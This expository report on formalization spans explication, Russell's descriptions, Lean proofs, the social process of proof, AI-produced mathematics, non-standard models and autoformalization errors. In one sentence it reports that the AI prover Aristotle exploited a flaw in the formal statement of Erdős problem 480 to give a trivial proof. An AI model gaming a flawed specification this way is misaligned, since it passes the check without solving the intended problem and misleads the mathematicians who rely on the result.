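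A temperature scale lets people say "21 degrees" instead of "warm", which avoids the sorites paradox, but it doesn't set a boundary for "warm". Anyone who has to decide whether a classroom is warm enough for children still has to choose a figure.

### Changing the subject

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought explication was the wrong method for most philosophical problems. In a 1963 essay, he compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that using scientific concepts to solve a problem about everyday ones is "to change the subject".

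Pinder reconstructs the argument with a puzzle about warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to think one of them is right and the other wrong, so the plate appears to be neither warm nor cold, which most people would find strange.

If Jessica and Luke talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears. A thermometer shows 24 degrees, and if Jessica thinks the temperature is high and Luke thinks it is low, at least one of them is mistaken. But switching to temperature doesn't explain what was wrong with the original reasoning or why it was tempting. Perhaps "warm" partly describes the plate and partly the person touching it, which nobody could find out by studying thermometers.

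A philosopher could choose a replacement closer to the ordinary concept. She might define "warm" as what would feel warm to a typical healthy person at room temperature, and suggest that Jessica and Luke have an equal claim to be typical. Strawson answered that she would have to explain how her definition relates to the ordinary word. That explanation, rather than the definition, would clarify the ordinary concept, and she could have given it on its own.

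Carnap replied that a natural language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine built for cutting them, and nobody accuses him of evading the problem of using a pocketknife correctly. The philosopher Patrick Maher, though he defends explication, pointed out that this comparison doesn't address Strawson's concern. Strawson was writing about people who want to understand natural language itself, whereas the bacteriologist wants to learn about bacteria and not about the pocketknife.

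Maher's own defence is better, because it shows how an exact concept can help people understand an inexact one. Take the claim that finding a black crow confirms that all crows are black. A natural way to make "confirms" exact is to say that evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. Suppose that an island has 1,000 birds and you know that one of two descriptions is true, each equally likely:

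- There are 10 crows, all of them black.
- There are 100 crows, of which 99 are black and one is white.

A bird caught at random has a 1% chance of being a black crow on the first description and a 9.9% chance on the second. Catching a black crow therefore lowers the probability that all the crows are black from 50% to about 9%. The original claim was incomplete because it didn't say what else the person who finds the crow already knows. The exact definition makes this omission easier to notice, though you can see it in ordinary English afterwards.

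Pinder argues that Maher's method doesn't refute Strawson, who objected to replacing the old concept, because the method keeps the old concept and compares the new one with it. An astronomer who wants to classify objects in the solar system can drop the old concept of a planet without losing anything she needs, but someone puzzled about warmth has to keep considering the concept "warm", even if she also uses others.

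### The present King of France

Strawson had already had a similar dispute with Bertrand Russell. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, asked what "The present King of France is bald" means, given that France has no king. He thought it could not be nonsense, because it is plainly false. His analysis, in the notation used here, is:

(5) ∃x (King(x) ∧ ∀y (King(y) → y = x) ∧ Bald(x))

An exact replacement for "The King of France is bald" is "Someone is King of France, nobody else is, and he is bald." The replacement is false because nobody is King of France. It still has a meaning because no part of it stands for the king himself.

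Russell tested his theory on puzzles, which he thought served logic as experiments serve physics. By the law of excluded middle, it seems that the king must either be bald or not be bald. Yet he would not appear in a list of everything that is bald or in a list of everything that isn't. (Russell joked that followers of Hegel, who love a synthesis, would probably conclude that he wears a wig.) The solution is that the "not" in "The King of France is not bald" can have two scopes:

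(6) ∃x (King(x) ∧ ∀y (King(y) → y = x) ∧ ¬Bald(x))

(7) ¬∃x (King(x) ∧ ∀y (King(y) → y = x) ∧ Bald(x))

Formula (6) means that there is exactly one king and he has hair, so it is false. Formula (7) negates the whole claim that there is exactly one king and he is bald, so it is true. Only (7) is the negation of (5), so the law of excluded middle still holds.

Strawson objected in 1950 that this is not how people use such sentences. If someone told you today that the King of France was bald, you would say that France doesn't have a king, rather than "That's false". Strawson thought the speaker assumes that there is a king but doesn't assert it, so if there is none, the question of whether the remark is true or false doesn't arise. He also doubted that "the" always implies that there is only one of something, since people say "the table" even though there are many tables. According to the Stanford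 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he opposed theories like Russell's because he thought they overestimated how closely ordinary language resembles formal languages.

Russell answered in 1957 that he had wanted to replace people's usual confused thoughts with a more accurate one. His theory is therefore an explication in Carnap's sense, and a good one by Carnap's standards. It agrees with ordinary usage when exactly one thing fits the description, and it is useful in mathematics. Anyone who wants to write "the smallest prime above 10" can see from a formula like (5) that they need to prove that such a number exists and that there is only one.

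Strawson was right about what the formula leaves out, and the omission can cause trouble outside philosophy. Suppose a tax office requires the applicant's spouse to sign a form, and a program checks whether "The applicant's spouse has signed" is true. If the programmer has followed Russell, the sentence is false for an unmarried applicant, and the program rejects the form for a missing signature. A clerk would see that the question doesn't arise. The programmer can fix this by adding a third value, "not applicable", so a formal language can express Strawson's distinction too. But she first has to learn the distinction from how people use the word "the", because the formula omits it.

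## What a formal proof communicates and what it does not

Formal languages ought to do best in mathematics, where terms have exact definitions and claims seldom depend on who is speaking. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A textbook might prove it like this:

> Let m and n be even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even.

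Here are the same theorem and proof in Lean:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exists a + b
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines state the theorem. Nat is Lean's name for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and hm and hn label the assumptions that m and n are each twice some number. The proof starts after "by". Its first two lines name those two numbers a and b and label the equations m = 2 * a and n = 2 * b as ha and hb. The third line proposes a + b as the number c that the theorem requires. The last line (rw is short for "rewrite") replaces one string of symbols with another until nothing remains to prove:

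| Equation used | What remains to prove |
|---|---|
| (none yet) | m + n = 2 * (a + b) |
| ha | 2 * a + n = 2 * (a + b) |
| hb | 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b) |
| Nat.mul_add | 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * a + 2 * b |

Nat.mul_add is the theorem in Lean's library that k * (x + y) = k * x + k * y. After the last replacement the two sides match symbol for symbol, so Lean accepts the proof.

### Checking without regard to meaning

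Lean expands commands such as rw into a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, so the kernel would still accept the theorem if you renamed it "odd_add_odd".

This indifference is why people can trust the kernel's verdict. A referee who expects a theorem to be true may overlook a gap in the proof, but the kernel checks every step regardless of what anyone expects. The kernel is also short enough for experts to inspect, and anyone who doubts it can run the proof through a kernel someone else wrote. Leibniz hoped that people would settle disputes by calculating, and two mathematicians who disagree about whether a Lean proof is valid can do that.

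Ignoring meaning also makes proofs more general. *Formal vs informal proof*, a page on Trinity College Dublin's mathematics site, says that a formal proof holds under every interpretation that makes its assumptions true, while an informal argument may be correct under only one. The proof about even numbers relies only on the law for multiplying out brackets, so the same steps work for negative numbers and polynomials if the matching law replaces Nat.mul_add.

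Lean checks only the proof of the statement in the file, which may not be the statement the mathematician had in mind. A file can also compile with a proof missing, because Lean accepts the word "sorry" in its place and gives only a warning. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026), a self-described non-expert who formalizes theorems with AI, thinks many newcomers don't know the risks of trusting an AI's proof just because it compiles. The recommended precaution is to keep the theorem statements in a separate folder and run a program that compares the finished proofs with them.

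### From a sketch to the full text

In *On Formalization* (1955), the logician Hao Wang imagined five versions of one new proof. Its discoverer first sketches it aloud, then writes an abstract giving the basic idea, then an article for people working on related problems. Later it appears in a textbook, and finally someone writes it out in the style of *Principia Mathematica*, the three volumes in which Whitehead and Russell derived elementary mathematics from logic. Each version is more formal than the one before and generally longer.

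Each step should also be easier to follow, since it leaves less for the reader to fill in. But Wang doubted that the proof as a whole becomes clearer, and even single steps may not. Readers are so used to skipping some steps that spelling them out feels less natural. Few readers of the textbook proof about even numbers ask why 2a + 2b equals 2(a + b), but the Lean proof has to cite a law for it.

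Which version of a proof works best depends on the reader. The better she knows the problem, the less detail she needs, though even an expert can't fill in the gaps if too much is missing. Mathematicians who leave out steps rely on shared knowledge, just as zookeepers who say "bat" rely on their colleagues to know they mean the animal.

Wang also gave an example in which mathematics might have communicated better than plain words. An elderly English political figure complained that no eminent physicist would pass judgement on his new theory of ether. The man stressed how closely the theory resembled the last paragraph of an article by Paul Dirac, and dismissed the mathematics in Dirac's article as inessential. Wang suspected that physicists would have answered more definitely if the man had included some comparable mathematics of his own. For people who know the notation, a short formula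 can express an idea more precisely than many pages of words.

Writing out every step of a proof can also help its author. People sometimes understand a proof but cannot follow it a few days later. Wang thought it reasonable to respond by writing out all the implicit steps once, although for some people this becomes a habit that hinders them in certain branches of mathematics.

### Questions that needed a definition

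Wang admitted that formal definitions often look like platitudes in obscure language and are harder to learn than the everyday notions they replace. But they can make a question answerable. One of his examples is whether a continuous curve can fill a square.

If a curve is a line that someone draws without lifting the pen, it seems that a curve cannot fill a square, because a line has no width. The formal definition treats a curve as a moving point, with a position f(t) for each time t from 0 to 1. The curve is continuous if, for every time t and every distance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that f(s) is within ε of f(t) whenever s is within δ of t. This definition does not limit how much of the square the point may visit.

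Giuseppe Peano found a curve that visits all of it in 1890, and David Hilbert published a simpler one the next year:

1. Divide the square into four smaller squares and the time into four equal parts. The point spends one part in each square, always moving to a neighbouring one.
2. Divide each small square and each part of the time in the same way, and continue without end. After n rounds there are 4ⁿ squares with sides of 1/2ⁿ.
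3. At two times less than 1/4ⁿ apart, the point is in the same square or in two neighbouring ones, so its positions are at most √5/2ⁿ apart. This distance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the curve is continuous.
4. Any place in the original square lies inside a series of ever smaller squares, and the point reaches it at the time those squares determine.

Someone could object that this definition is not what they meant by a curve. That would be a fair criticism of how well the definition captures the informal concept, but nobody could have had this argument before the definition existed.

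The same is true of Church and Turing's result that no mechanical procedure can identify every logical truth. A mathematician can show that a procedure exists by producing one, but to show that none exists, she needs a definition that covers every possible procedure.

Like Carapezza and D'Agostino, Wang favoured separate formal languages for particular problems over one ideal language. He did not recommend formalizing everything, and he compared many attempts at it to taking an aeroplane to visit a friend in the same town.

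### Proof as a message

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a proof becomes convincing through its readers. In their account, a mathematician with a new proof first explains it to a colleague. If the colleague finds it plausible, the mathematician writes it up for referees and other readers to examine. People who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of his law of quadratic reciprocity, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through this process, and almost nobody writes out the formal deduction.

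Mathematicians sometimes accept flawed proofs. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. But De Millo and colleagues stressed that other mathematicians, not formal logic, corrected such errors.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that formal proofs of program correctness can never gain support the way mathematical proofs do, through people discussing them and reusing their ideas. Such proofs are so long and tedious that nobody explains them to a friend or borrows an idea from them. The paper imagines a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic checker and gets back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED", which he could accept only on blind faith. It also predicts that no real program would ever receive that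 message.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that they had made excellent observations but drawn the wrong conclusions. He thought they had compared a sensible kind of engineering with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in.

Later work refuted the prediction. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its formal specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000. Readers don't have to take the proof on faith, because a proof assistant's kernel checked every step. The social process can also continue alongside formal proof. The volunteers who maintain Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, review each other's proofs, generalize them and build on them.

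One of De Millo and colleagues' own examples supports the formalizers. An American and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion began to favor the American result only when a third team's proof agreed with it. If both teams had been able to write their proofs for a proof assistant, it would have rejected at least one at a particular step.

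Another of their objections has held up better: the step from an informal requirement to a formal one cannot itself be formal.

### Understanding why a theorem is true

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston asked how mathematicians help people understand mathematics, rather than how they come to believe theorems. He accepted that mathematicians can fill in gaps and correct errors when they need to, but he thought their theorems were reliable mainly because they think carefully and critically about ideas, rather than because they check formal arguments.

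The derivative was one of his examples. A student can think of it as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object or the straight line that best fits the curve near a point. All of these agree with the formal definition, but a person who knows only that definition will struggle to see where derivatives might be useful.

Thurston also drew on his own career. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and other mathematicians soon began to leave the field. He thought one reason was that his papers proved the results without conveying the way of thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought.

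This account relies on Thurston's memory of why other people changed subjects. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars have used his essay, warns against generalizing from quotations by famous mathematicians, because surveys show that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. Still, his distinction does not depend on his authority, because readers can recognize it from their own experience of following each line of a proof without seeing why the author chose those lines.

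### What formalization costs

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began designing Automath, the first language for computer-checked proofs, in the second half of the 1960s. Dechesne and Nederpelt, in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*, describe his aim as a fully formal version of how mathematicians ordinarily express themselves. He reported that careful textbook mathematics grew by a factor of perhaps 10 or 20 when his group translated it. He was encouraged that the factor did not rise as they got further into a book, because a rising factor would soon have made advanced mathematics impossible to formalize.

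Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, turned this into a measurement. He divided the size of the formal text by the size of the original, after compressing both files so that long symbol names and blank spaces would not distort the comparison. A book on the foundations of arithmetic came to 42 kilobytes in its ordinary form and 155 in Automath, a factor of 3.7. He later added other cases in *The "de Bruijn factor"*:

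| Original text | Proof system | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Book on the foundations of arithmetic | Automath | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on image processing | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Four pages on continuous lattices | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Three pages on infinite series | HOL | 3.7 |
| One page of topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |
| One page of number theory | HOL | 0.44 |

Six of Wiedijk's ten measurements lie between 3.1 and 4.1. He suspected that this was because people choose texts whose difficulty suits their system, and he did not consider it a law of nature. The factor measures only length, and a short formal proof can take weeks to write.

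He suggested that people would use proof checkers for serious work once the factor fell below some threshold. In the last two years AI has made that threshold less important, because people no longer have to write all the formal text themselves. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its program Gauss had finished a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks. Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich had set this as a challenge in January 2024, and volunteers had completed only part of it.

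A year later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said it took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalize and verify it. If these figures are right, formalizing and verifying the proof took less than a fifth as long as finding it.

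Formal proofs can also make up for the unreliability of the language models that write them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues note that these models reason increasingly well but are too unreliable for much mathematical research. They therefore had models work on open problems by writing formal proofs, so that a checker could reject the invalid ones. Checking a long proof this way does not make it quicker for a person to read.

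### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

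About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, and worried mainly about those without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. His advice makes sense, since a proof assistant catches sign errors and human readers often miss them. (Even for the verified results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, noted four days after the release.)

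People complained that they couldn't understand the manuscripts, and more Lean proofs would not have changed that. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof might have assured him that the result was true, but he wanted to know how the model had solved the problem.

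A formal proof also does not show that a result is interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed notable to him, and only one had a Lean proof.

A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without helping people understand why, as the Navier–Stokes solution shows. The solution consisted of a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for a computer to check. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true are studying an argument that no computer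 has checked.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that it matters whether people understand a theorem they know to be true, because mathematicians who grasped the new ideas could use them for other things, some of them practical. He allows one exception, since people might be happy to leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI as well. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advises on such releases described OpenAI's release as the start of human understanding of the work, not its completion.

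A formal proof can help at this stage, even if nobody reads it. Mathematicians spent weeks on the Navier–Stokes paper partly because the Lean proof gave them reason to think there was something correct to find.

### Numbers that nobody intended

The kernel can check a proof about whole numbers without any information about what Nat refers to. It may seem that the axioms supply this information. The usual ones, named after Peano, include these:

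- Every number has a successor, different numbers have different successors, and 0 is not the successor of any number.
- If 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. (This is the principle of induction.)

Russell noticed that series other than the natural numbers also satisfy Peano's axioms. For example, the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on satisfy them if "0" denotes 1 and "successor" means adding 2. This is fairly harmless, because the odd numbers form the same pattern under different names.

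A more serious problem arises in first-order logic, the ordinary predicate logic used so far, in which "every" ranges over things but not over sets or properties of things. Induction then becomes a list of axioms, one for each property that the language can express. Add axioms for addition and multiplication, and the result still holds of structures with extra elements, which logicians call non-standard models. The argument has four steps:

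1. Add a new name, c, and an endless list of further axioms: c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on.
2. Any proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of them. If the last one it uses is c ≠ 1,000, let c denote 1,001. All the axioms in the proof are then true of the ordinary numbers, so it cannot end in a contradiction.
3. No contradiction therefore follows from the whole list. Kurt Gödel proved in his 1929 dissertation that any first-order axioms from which no contradiction follows are true in some structure.
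4. In that structure, c denotes something that is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, although all the original axioms are true there.

Wang called such extras "queer things". They are hard to detect from inside the language. The axioms imply that every number is even or odd, so c is one or the other, and the sum of two even extras is even. Adding more first-order axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers doesn't rule out the extras, because the same four steps apply to the longer list.

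One response is to state induction for all sets of numbers, not just for properties that the language can express. The set of ordinary numbers contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the stronger principle it contains every number, and c cannot exist. But the rules then have to determine what "all sets" means, and Wang used an argument of Georg Cantor's to show that they can't. The sets that a formal system can prove to exist can be put in a numbered list. The set of every number n that does not belong to the nth set is missing from this list, because it differs from the first set in whether it contains 1, from the second in whether it contains 2, and so on. Lean has a strong principle of induction, but a program can also list everything Lean's rules prove, so they leave the same gap.

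This makes little practical difference to mathematicians, because whatever follows from the axioms is true of the ordinary numbers, even if it is also true of something else. But the result counts against the idea that a set of rules, if explicit enough, could fix what its symbols refer to without help from its users.

This doesn't show that English does better. Someone could explain that the natural numbers are what you reach from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, and most people would understand. But a listener who thought "finitely many" included c could agree with every word and still have the extra numbers in mind.

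## Errors in translating a statement into a formula

Proof assistants, and tools that check programs against a formula, don't check whether the formula matches what its author meant. For a program, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define a translation as correct if the formula allows exactly the pairs of input and output that the user intends. Only the user knows which pairs those are, so software can't check this directly.

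### Too permissive and too restrictive

Dai and colleagues use a short programming exercise as an example. Given a list of numbers, a program should return the position (counting from 0) of the last number that is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. In [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], only the 0 is smaller than the number before it, so the answer is 1.

Let r be the program's output, let Drop(i) mean that the number at position i is smaller than the one before it, and let ∨ stand for "or". Here are three attempts at a translation:

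(8) r = −1 ∨ (Drop(r) ∧ ∀i (Drop(i) → i ≤ r))

(9) Drop(r) ∧ ∀i (Drop(i) → i ≤ r)

(10) (r = −1 ∧ ¬∃i Drop(i)) ∨ (Drop(r) ∧ ∀i (Drop(i) → i ≤ r))

| List | Intended output | (8) admits | (9) admits | (10) admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | 1 | −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 3] | −1 | −1 | nothing | −1 |

Formula (8) is too permissive, (9) is too restrictive and (10) is correct. A formula can also be both too permissive and too restrictive. If the translator wrote "first" instead of "last", the formula for [3, 1, 2, 0] would wrongly admit 1 and wrongly reject 3.

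Suppose a programmer's search stops before it reaches position 1. The program then returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and a checker that uses (8) approves it. Formula (9) instead rejects even a correct program when the list is in ascending order. Programmers are more likely to notice this second error, since the rejection gives them a failure to investigate.

Researchers describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses them in the opposite sense to Dai and colleagues:

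| Property of the formula | Dai and colleagues | Lahiri |
|---|---|---|
| Admits everything intended | complete | sound |
| Admits nothing unintended | sound | complete |

So formula (8) is complete but unsound in one paper's terms, and sound but incomplete in the other's.

Experts can fail to notice that a formula is too permissive. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. The specification should also have required every shared element to be in the result. An automated test found the fault by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them. But someone has to supply the correct outputs,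 and Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right.

### Criteria for a good formalization

Philosophers looked for a general test of whether a formula correctly translates a statement long before language models began writing formulas. In *Adequate Formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2007) complain that textbooks mostly teach formalization by example and treat it as an art. They examine the criteria that other philosophers had proposed.

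Under one criterion, a formula correctly translates a sentence if every valid inference that uses the formula, as a premise or a conclusion, remains valid when people replace the formula with the sentence and judge the result informally. Formula (2) from the start of this report fails this test as a translation of "Every student read a book" in its usual sense, because the formula entails that there is one book that every student read, which doesn't follow from the sentence.

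This criterion can only expose bad translations, not confirm good ones, because every formula has infinitely many consequences. For example, φ entails φ ∨ ψ for any ψ. The criterion is also circular, because using it against (2) relies on a translation of "There is one book that every student read", which needs testing too. Finally, the single letter p meets the criterion as a translation of "Every student read a book", although p shows nothing about students or books.

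Another criterion compares the conditions under which the sentence and the formula are true. "All animals have a head" and ∀x (Animal(x) → HasHead(x)) are both true exactly when the set of animals lies within the set of things with heads. Stating the condition generally saves people from checking infinitely many cases. But the truth table for p ∨ q, the formula for "Cameron is a mother or Cameron is a woman", has a row in which Cameron is a mother but not a woman. Baumgartner and Lampert assume that this is impossible, so nobody could coherently judge whether the sentence would be true in that case. Anyone making the comparison must first delete that row, which requires knowing how the meanings of "mother" and "woman" are related.

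Baumgartner and Lampert conclude that people can't separate formalization from the analysis of meaning. In their view, logic can clarify the structure of an informal argument, but it can't provide an independent test of whether the argument is valid, because people have already decided which inferences the sentences allow by the time they trust the formulas.

The same difficulty explains why there is no mechanical test of whether a formula matches a sentence. A program would need a representation of the sentence's meaning to compare the two, and producing that representation is already a translation. In 2007 Baumgartner and Lampert doubted that anyone would find a mechanical procedure even for producing formalizations, partly because sentences depend so much on context. Language models now routinely produce formalizations, but with no guarantee that they are correct. A model can also judge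 whether a formula matches a sentence, but it may misread the sentence in the same way as the model that wrote the formula.

### Erdős problem 124

Mathematicians have the same trouble even with problems that take only a few lines to state. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. So the text that people later translate into Lean is already an interpretation.

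Problem 124 starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. For example, 100 = 3⁴ + 4² + 3¹.

The difficulty depends on whether people may use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If they may, a short argument shows that the answer is yes:

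1. List all the powers in order of size, with a separate 1 for each base. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
2. Suppose the powers listed before some power N can make every number from 0 up to their total, T. If N is at most T + 1, then including N makes every number up to T + N possible. (This step is known as Brown's criterion.)
3. The powers of a base d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). For d = 3 and N = 9, they are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, or 8/2.
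4. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, T is at least N − 1. So N is never more than T + 1, and no gap ever appears.

Without the zeroth powers, the bases 3, 4 and 7 can't make 1 or 2, and the argument fails at the start. The bases must also have no common factor, because if they were all multiples of 3, for example, every sum would be too. Erdős and three colleagues posed this harder version in 1996 and proved it for 3, 4 and 7.

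In late November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by Harmonic. Aristotle found a proof in Lean within hours. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute". Alexeev said he believed the Lean statement was faithful to the one on Bloom's website, and slightly stronger.

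In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion on the Lean Zulip chat, Kevin Buzzard wrote that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But it was the easier of two versions, about as hard as a competition problem, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the 1996 version. Terence Tao, in a post quoted on Hacker News, explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them.

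Reports that Aristotle proved an easier problem than the one intended are therefore only partly confirmed. Aristotle did solve the easier version, but the Lean statement matched what Erdős had published. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it. He also mentioned weak evidence against this: the 1996 paper doesn't include the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it, and Erdős may later have asked the easier question in earnest.

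The mathematician John Baez reports that the formal statement of problem 480 contained an error, which Aristotle used to find a trivial proof. Someone could have caught this error by comparing the Lean code with the English text, but the same comparison for problem 124 would have found nothing wrong.

A good translator sometimes has to depart from the text to correct an error. Primereboot's copy of the website's entry for problem 124 has a misprint that puts the largest base into every fraction. Read literally, the condition excludes 3, 4 and 7, since three times 1/6 is only 1/2, yet the same entry lists them as a solved case. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a Lean version of the problem, uses the condition that mathematicians would take the entry to mean. It also states the versions with and without zeroth powers as separate theorems.

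### Making translations check each other

When the author isn't available, a program can at least compare several translations of the same sentence. The simplest method is a vote, but Dai and colleagues show how it can fail. They had the language model Qwen3.6-Flash translate the exercise about the last drop 30 times. Eight of the translations made the same mistake as (8), and only five were correct, so the vote chose a wrong translation.

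Dai and colleagues try to make such shared mistakes less likely by having the model write in two artificial languages. A program collects ten sample translations and cuts them into pieces in two ways, one for each language. For the formula p(v) → q(v), one language might have a single sign for "p(v) → …", with a gap to fill, while the other has separate signs for p(v), → and q(v). The model then translates the exercise ten times in each language. The method accepts a formula only if a solver (a program that reasons about formulas) proves it equivalent to one written in the other language. In this exercise, it accepted the correct translation.

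They tested the method on HumanEval+, a collection of fairly simple programming exercises, and on LiveCodeBench, which contains harder problems from competitions. A formula counted as correct if it passed tests with correct outputs and rejected the outputs of programs with known bugs. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

| Method | Accepted formulas that were correct, HumanEval+ | Accepted formulas that were correct, LiveCodeBench |
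|---|---|---|
| No check | 21% | 9% |
| Translation into English and back | 28% | 11% |
| Vote | 42% | 28% |
| Two artificial languages | 52% | 50% |

Translating a formula into English and back does little to catch a misreading. If a model accurately describes (8) in English and then accurately translates the description, it gets (8) again.

Even with two languages, about half the accepted formulas were wrong. Qwen3.6-Flash did better, but it and GPT-5.4 mini are both small, fast models, so the figures don't show what the strongest models can do. Across the models, the method accepted a formula for only 30% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, while voting accepted one for 73% and 49%. But the initial samples contained a correct formula for only 39% and 13% of the tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones.

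How much agreement proves depends on how often wrong translations coincide. On HumanEval+, two wrong translations in the same language were equivalent 25% of the time, compared with 22% when they came from different artificial languages. To see what this means, suppose a model translates a sentence correctly 40% of the time, its attempts are independent, and correct translations always agree. Two attempts are both correct with probability 0.16 and both wrong with probability 0.36. If 25% of the wrong pairs agree, then an agreeing pair is correct with probability

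0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25 × 0.36) = 64%.

At 22% the figure rises only to 67%. On LiveCodeBench the rate of shared errors fell further, from 10% to 6%.

Disagreement between translations can be more informative. In another exercise, a program has to decide whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word. The instructions don't cover the case where the word to look for is empty. All ten translations into one artificial language required the answer "true" in this case, while eight of the ten translations into the other required "false". Someone who saw only one set would have thought the instructions were clear.

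### Asking about a single case

A program can turn a disagreement like this into a specific question. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a tool that does this. Monty translates English statements about what code should do, such as "the result is positive". Some people use "positive" only for numbers above zero, while others include zero.

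If the code sometimes returns 0, a tool that assumes the statement is true of the code will choose x ≥ 0, which hides a bug if the programmer meant x > 0. Monty therefore keeps the best translation that the code satisfies and the best one that it violates. A language model judges how well each candidate matches the original by translating the candidate back into English and comparing the two texts clause by clause. If both candidates score well enough, Monty finds a case where they differ, here an output of 0, and asks the programmer whether that output is acceptable.

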